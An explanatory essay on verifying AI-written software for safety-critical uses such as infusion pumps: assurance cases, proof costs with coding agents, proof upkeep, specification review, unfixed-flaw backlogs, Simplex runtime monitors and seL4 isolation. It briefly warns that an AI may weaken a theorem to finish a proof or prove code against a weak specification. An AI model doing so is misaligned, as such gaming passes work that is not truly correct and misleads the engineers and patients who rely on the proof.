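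Other bodies have covered parts of the subject. ELISA notes that a draft international standard on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. France's and Germany's cybersecurity agencies jointly advised developers in 2024 to check and understand the code that AI assistants generate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on medical devices that contain an AI model, which is a different problem from AI-written code.

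No company seems to have announced a certified aircraft system or medical device that contains code written by a coding agent. Some may exist, because companies have little reason to publicize how they wrote their code. Vendors are preparing for the market. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises a product that combines AI code generation with SPARK proofs and records of requirements.

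### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It brings proofs, tests and reviews together and explains why they are sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy in which each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence. They divide the work of verification into three parts, which for the pump could look like this:

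| Claim | What it means for the pump | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specification meets the requirements for safe dosing | A pharmacist's review, accident reports from earlier pumps |
| Correctness | The program meets the specification | A proof about the dose function, tests on the pump's own processor |
| Innocuity | Code that serves no requirement does no harm | Traceability records, a review of unused library functions |

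If the pharmacist's review is worthless, the proof is still valid, but the argument that the pump is safe has a gap. Writing that argument down as a safety case makes such gaps easier to see. ISO 26262 requires a safety case, and the FDA recommends one for infusion pumps. DO-178C doesn't explicitly require one, but an FAA report sets out the argument implicit in the standard.

Bloomfield and Rushby also use assurance cases to justify introducing a system gradually. Suppose the evidence makes engineers 95 percent confident that the pump's software has no faults, and it then runs for 10,000 hours without a failure. They can expect roughly another 100,000 hours without one, which might cover a small number of pumps in their first year. That year's experience then supports using more pumps in the second. The first patients bear more risk than later ones, and the argument works only if future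 operation resembles past operation. If an agent rewrites the software every month, much of the earlier experience no longer counts as evidence.

The main criticism of assurance cases, made by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, is that they encourage people to argue for a conclusion they have already chosen. A company that wants to sell a pump will look for evidence that the pump is safe, and each item it finds makes the case more impressive. In 2006, a year after its safety case was completed, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

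Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should actively look for reasons to reject a case. They want a case to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no remaining doubt could change its conclusion. Reviewers record each doubt, called a *defeater*, and the team must either answer it with evidence or change the case. For example, a reviewer might suspect that the proof about the dose function doesn't cover heavy patients. If the precondition limits the patient's weight to 60 kilograms, the reviewer is right, and the claim that the pump is safe for all adults fails.

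This is a better method, but how well it works depends on who looks for the doubts. Engineers who wrote the case and need it to succeed will probably find fewer than outsiders who gain nothing from approval. Who looks matters more with AI, because an agent can quickly write a long and convincing case for almost any system. Another agent, preferably running on a different model, could search for defeaters just as quickly.

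## What limits these safeguards at scale

A coding agent can draft an assurance case in minutes, but the evidence behind it takes computing power and people's time. The fourth premise of the argument for combining proof, testing and review is that projects have the resources for all three. Testing is routine on most serious projects, so the doubts are mainly about proof, which used to be far too expensive for ordinary software, and review, which takes hours that only people can supply.

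### What proofs used to cost and what they cost now

The traditional example of a labor-intensive proof is that of seL4, a *microkernel*, the smallest core of an operating system, which controls memory and passes messages between programs. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. That is about two lines of C per person per working day. The team spent roughly ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the kernel, according to Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*.

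Some kinds of code took much less work to verify. Microsoft's *Project Everest* describes EverCrypt, a cryptographic library with 41,000 lines of verified C and assembly, which took about three person-years. That is about thirty times as many lines per person-year as seL4. EverCrypt's developers wrote in F*, a language that passes many proof obligations to an automatic solver and can generate the C code. But Langley notes that it's easy to write something that keeps a solver running for hours, and that regular users develop a "sixth sense" for what it will accept.

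The 2026 proof about xv6 allows a rough comparison with seL4 because the two kernels are of similar size:

| Project | Code covered | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 | 20 person-years |
| EverCrypt | 41,000 lines of C and assembly | 107,000, including the source code | 2.6 | About 3 person-years |
| xv6, with AI agents | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | 240 | Two researchers over 102 days |

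Even if both researchers worked on xv6 every day, they spent less than one person-year. Comparing this with seL4 somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because the seL4 team had to invent methods that later projects could reuse, and the two teams proved different things. The xv6 project also needed a lot of expert direction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail, helped design its intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. Agents have cut the labor from decades to months, but few software teams include anyone who could write those prompts.

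When people wrote every line of a proof, its length was a fair measure of the labor it took. The xv6 proof has ten times as many lines per line of code as the seL4 proof but took a fraction of the labor. Length still matters when a computer checks the proof, because a badly built proof can exhaust the computer's memory.

Agents replace much of the labor cost with a bill for *tokens*, the short pieces of text in which AI companies measure use. In Anthropic's account of its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a team of agents produced about six billion output tokens in a little under two weeks. They used an internal model with no public price, but the cost of the output is simple to work out for any assumed price:

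```
6 billion tokens  =  6,000 × 1 million tokens

at  $10 per million:   6,000 × $10  =   $60,000
at  $50 per million:   6,000 × $50  =  $300,000
```

The text that agents read would add to the cost. The theorem is pure mathematics, so these amounts give only a rough sense of what a very large proof might cost. By comparison, 20 person-years at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $4 million.

Hickey reports a more direct measurement for ordinary software. An agent wrote five components in Rust, with and without a specification and proof, and the results were checked with hidden tests. Adding the specification and proof raised the cost of all five components, to at most 2.9 times the original and to less than 1.4 times for three of them. The experiment used one model and three runs per condition, and Hickey doesn't claim that the figures would be similar for larger programs.

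An overhead of that size is acceptable for an infusion pump's dosing code but probably not for a photo editor. It includes only the agent's work, however. The agent wrote its own specifications, and checking that they describe the right program takes additional work. Code is also easier to prove correct against a weak specification, so a low overhead isn't necessarily a good sign.

The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for small components whose failure would have serious consequences. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor similarly advises funders of security work that widely used programs of under 200,000 lines are the safer investment, though still a costly one, and that they should have a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified version, since it doesn't protect anyone who keeps using the old one.

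### What a change does to a proof

Engineers rarely finish a program once and leave it alone, so they also have to pay to keep its proofs up to date. The cost depends on what changes:

| Change to the pump's software | Proof about the source code | Proof about the compiled binary |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer moves the multiplication into a separate function | The theorem is still true, but its proof may fail | Often fails, because instructions move |
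| The hospital adds a daily maximum | The postcondition changes, so the program and the proof both need work | The same |
| The team installs a new compiler | The proof still holds, but now relies on a different compiler | Often fails, because the compiler produces different instructions |

The first row is the most frustrating because nothing is wrong with the program. A proof in a language like Lean is a list of instructions, such as "replace this function's name with its definition". If a programmer moves a multiplication from that definition into a helper function, the instruction no longer exposes it, and the next instruction, which needs the multiplication, fails. The seL4 team used the term "proof engineering" for structuring proofs so that such changes do less damage. Langley suggests that teams may need less of it once agents can write a new proof.

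*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) measured how often proofs still work after refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, those from AI provers still worked on 43.0 percent of the reorganized programs, compared with 10.8 percent for the reference proofs. A difference in length doesn't explain the gap. The AI proofs may depend less on the exact layout of the program, but they still failed on more than half of the reorganized programs.

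A fixed edit that inserted one name into the proof, typically that of a new helper function, repaired 109 of the 139 failures where it applied. The AI proofs broke less often than the reference proofs, but the edit repaired a smaller share of them, 58 of 85 (68 percent) compared with 51 of 54 (94 percent). The experiment provides little evidence about harder repairs, because a fixed edit can't supply a new argument. It also used small, specialized provers, and general agents can now write and repair far longer proofs.

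Changing a program's behavior can require a new argument in its proof. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes such a case for a garbage collector, which frees memory a program no longer needs. This collector sorts objects by age. The original proof assumed that programs never modify an object after creating it, so an old object couldn't refer to a younger one. If programs can modify objects, it can, and a collector that examines only the young objects might free one that an old object still uses.

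To fix this, the developers kept a list of modified old objects for the garbage collector to check. They wrote the data structures, much of the new specification and some of the proofs themselves before AI helped with the rest. People still have to check that the AI hasn't weakened a theorem to finish a proof.

Agents can also change a program and its proof together. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system called ACDC for compilers such as Axon. Tests record wrong results and any optimizations that the proved checker rejected. An agent then uses this record to repair the compiler and update any affected proofs, including those about the checker. The researchers knew of no earlier system in which an automatic repair to the code triggered an automatic update of the proofs.

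Agents kept the binary-level proofs for xv6 up to date through 26 new versions of the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved the whole development, 1.6 million lines of proof, from Rocq to Lean, which would once have been impractical. The updates and the move are good evidence that maintenance need not rule out proof for code that changes every week, at least where the people in charge know the proof well. No comparable record exists for an ordinary company whose proof expert has left.

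### Where the bottleneck moves

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the bottleneck, as Kleppmann predicted in 2025. How much human time easier proofs save depends on how long the specifications are and how fast people can read them.

Suppose agents write 10,000 lines of code a day, and reviewers read 200 lines an hour. The speed is an assumption, since the planted-fault experiments don't establish a safe one. If the specifications are one twentieth as long as the code, the hours are:

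```
reading every line:           10,000 / 200  =  50 hours a day
reading the specifications:      500 / 200  =  2.5 hours a day
```

If a person can read carefully for four hours a day, reviewing the code takes 13 people and reviewing the formal specifications takes one. But specifications are denser than code. If reviewers read them at 50 lines an hour, the work would take 10 hours a day and need three people. Reviewing specifications would stop saving labor only if reviewers slowed to 10 lines an hour.

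One twentieth is also an assumption. Hickey imagines a much better ratio of one to 200, while xv6 had a much worse one. Its definitions are about 70 percent as long as the kernel, and the processor model is about three times as long as the kernel. Most of that doesn't have to be written again, because the next program for the same processor can use the same model. The ratio will usually be worst for a team's first small program and improve as later programs reuse its definitions.

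Under the second policy, the agents write 2.5 million lines of code in 250 working days, and nobody reads them. The proofs rule out violations of the specification, but the code may still do harm in ways the specification doesn't mention. The pump's program could compute every dose correctly but still take two seconds to respond to the stop button, fill its memory after a month, or write patients' names to an error log.

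Hickey proposes to cover part of this gap by measuring speed and memory use automatically and setting formal limits on both. A separate agent would also write test cases directly from the original request and prove that the specification implies them. These checks would probably catch the slow button and the memory problem, but they would catch the names in the log only if somebody had thought of that risk. Reading every line wouldn't be dependable either, since reviewers without instructions almost never noticed the password in the error log. Assigning someone to examine everything the pump writes to its logs would take far less time and probably work better.

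In large projects, specifications from different teams can conflict. One team may require an infusion pump to stop whenever an alarm sounds, and another may require that a heart drug never stop flowing. Each rule is sensible by itself, but no program can satisfy both when an alarm sounds during a heart-drug infusion. Hickey calls this a "semantic merge conflict" and wants agents to look for such conflicts before writing any code. A solver can find the contradiction if both rules are formal, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide which rule takes priority.

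Deciding whether a specification serves its purpose is unlikely to become easier as quickly as proof has. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, argues that even a better programming language can't settle that question.

### More flaws than people can fix

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it. The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers. About 4 percent therefore had a recorded fix by November 2026. The true share may be higher, because some reports were recent and the ledger may not record every fix, but the gap is so large that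 these factors probably don't explain all of it.

A well-staffed organization can keep up with bug reports better than a small volunteer project can. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* describes how Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Many open-source libraries have only a few volunteers, who must reproduce each report, decide whether it matters, write or check a patch, and release a new version. If they can handle 10 reports a week and receive 15, they fall behind by 260 a year. A better bug-finding tool then makes the queue longer without making users safer, unless it also helps the volunteers choose which reports to handle first.

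Galois concludes that defenders can't win by patching and should prove critical components correct, so that whole classes of flaws never reach users. The company sells verification, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for classes of flaws that a specification can exclude. In the short run, though, verifying old software adds to its developers' backlog of bug reports. The work on CPython, for example, left Python's developers with hundreds of them.

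When an agent's new program fails a proof or a test before release, the agent can repair it at once, without waiting for an outside maintainer or for users to install an update. The backlog of unfixed flaws in released software is therefore a strong reason to apply the safeguards before release. The backlog also limits what the safeguards can do for the older code that new programs depend on. A new pump program, for example, may rely on a library whose maintainers have not yet fixed its known flaws.

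### Software that resists specification or proof

Keles writes that people used to ask how to prove a property of a program, and now ask what they still can't prove. Five kinds of software remain difficult to verify, for different reasons.

User interfaces have no complete definition of correctness. Engineers can prove that an infusion pump's screen always shows the dose the motor is delivering, and that the stop button works on every screen. But they can't prove that a tired nurse will notice a small "mcg" and understand that it means micrograms, so they have to test that in trials with nurses.

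Concurrent software does several tasks at once, and their steps can interleave in an enormous number of orders. Two tasks of 10 steps each have 184,756 possible orders, and a third such task raises the number to about 5.6 trillion. The no-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries avoided the problem by assuming a single thread. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used *separation logic*, in which each part of a proof may mention only the memory that its task currently owns. Shared memory has an invariant that every task must preserve. This let them reason about one function or one processor core at a time instead of listing the orders. Concurrent software can be verified this way, but experts had to design the invariants.

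**Numerical software** uses rounded numbers, so ordinary rules of arithmetic fail. In the standard 64-bit format, the order of operations can change an answer from 0 to 1:

```
(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶  =  0
(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1  =  1
```

In double-precision floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the format has no room for the final digit of 10¹⁶ + 1. A specification that demands the exact mathematical result would reject nearly every useful numerical program. Engineers must instead state how much error is acceptable and prove that the rounding errors from millions of steps stay below that limit.

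Machine-learned components often have no specification. Nobody can write a precise condition for "this scan shows a tumor", which is usually why developers chose machine learning. Engineers can sometimes prove narrower properties, such as that a very small change to the scan won't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

**Old systems without documentation** have behavior that users rely on but nobody has written down. Python has a manual, but Andrews and Zhang found little in it about odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while being looked up in it. Their agents wrote 613,318 lines of Lean to cover about 16 percent of CPython, including 100 percent of the grammar rules, 35 percent of the built-in types and 9 percent of the standard library. At the same rate, all of CPython would take nearly four million lines. Someone must also decide whether each oddity is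 a fault or a feature that other programs depend on.

### Proving only the part that protects the rest

Engineers can often avoid these difficulties by proving less. They leave the complicated program unproved and put a small, proved component between it and anything it could harm. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general design for this, called *Simplex*, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It works as follows:

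1. Engineers build a simple controller that keeps the system safe, even if it performs poorly, and verify it thoroughly.
2. They calculate the *recovery region*, meaning all the states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe.
3. A complex controller runs the system in normal operation. Nobody has to prove it correct.
4. At short, regular intervals, a monitor checks whether the system would still be in the recovery region at the next check, whatever the complex controller did in the meantime.
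5. If the answer is no, the monitor gives control to the simple controller.

Suppose a hospital robot travels toward a wall at 2 meters per second. The complex controller is an AI-written navigation program, and the simple controller only brakes, slowing the robot by 1 meter per second every second. The monitor checks ten times a second. In the worst case, the navigation program speeds up at 1 meter per second every second until the next check:

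```
distance covered before the next check:  2 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1²  =  0.205 m
speed at the next check:                 2 + 1 × 0.1             =  2.1 m/s
distance needed to brake from there:     2.1² / (2 × 1)          =  2.205 m
total:                                   0.205 + 2.205           =  2.41 m
```

The monitor must therefore start braking when less than 2.41 meters remain. If it waited until 2 meters remained, which is the braking distance at the current speed, the navigation program could make a collision unavoidable in the next tenth of a second. The calculation does not depend on how the navigation program works, so an agent can rewrite that program every day without affecting the proof.

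Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws from the older and simpler 747. Braking is an easy fallback for a ground vehicle, but an airplane can't stop in midair, so its simple controller has to be able to fly the plane. Similarly, cutting power to a pump that delivers a heart drug would prevent an overdose but might kill the patient, so a simple controller that maintains a steady, modest rate is safer than an off switch.

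Simplex depends on an accurate model of the physical system. On a wet floor where the brakes work half as well, the robot needs 4 meters to stop from 2 meters per second and will hit the wall, even though every proof is valid. The monitor also needs reliable sensors, preferably separate from the complex controller's. Some failures leave no time to recover, since a simple controller can't take back a private key that a messaging program has already sent to an attacker.

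The complex program must also be unable to interfere with the monitor. If the two share a computer, a fault in the navigation program could overwrite the monitor's memory. Proved *isolation* prevents this. An operating system kernel gives each program its own memory and a fixed list of permitted connections, and a proof shows that no program can bypass these limits.

The US defense research agency DARPA tried this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which began in 2012. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Engineers divided the software on its mission computer into compartments on top of seL4. Linux and the camera software, both unverified, ran in their own compartment.

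In 2015, DARPA gave professional attackers six weeks to try to hack a helicopter (Hartnett, 2016, *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*). They started with access to a compartment that handled nonessential functions such as the camera, but they couldn't break out of it or disrupt the helicopter's operation. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight test in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board, in which malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely and the pilot never had to touch the controls.

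The trials are good evidence that isolation can protect a large system without a proof of most of its code, but weaker evidence of how much protection it gives. A failed attack shows only that those attackers didn't succeed with the time and access they had. The seL4 proofs also assume correct hardware and don't rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns something from how long another takes. Dividing up the software also took substantial engineering work, and this is harder in a program whose parts all share the same data.

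AI agents may make isolation layers cheaper to build. In their xv6 theorem, Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove that an unverified program in a sandbox can't corrupt the kernel's memory or change any files except those it received access to when it started. The program can still print anything on the screen until the next restart. Because the theorem doesn't cover leaks between programs, the sandbox protects the system's integrity better than its users' privacy.

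An isolation layer cannot stop harm that arrives through a permitted connection. The pump's touchscreen program must be able to send a dose to the motor controller, so even a kernel with a perfect proof will let a wrong dose through. The pump also needs a formally verified monitor on that connection, and a pharmacist has to choose the monitor's limits.
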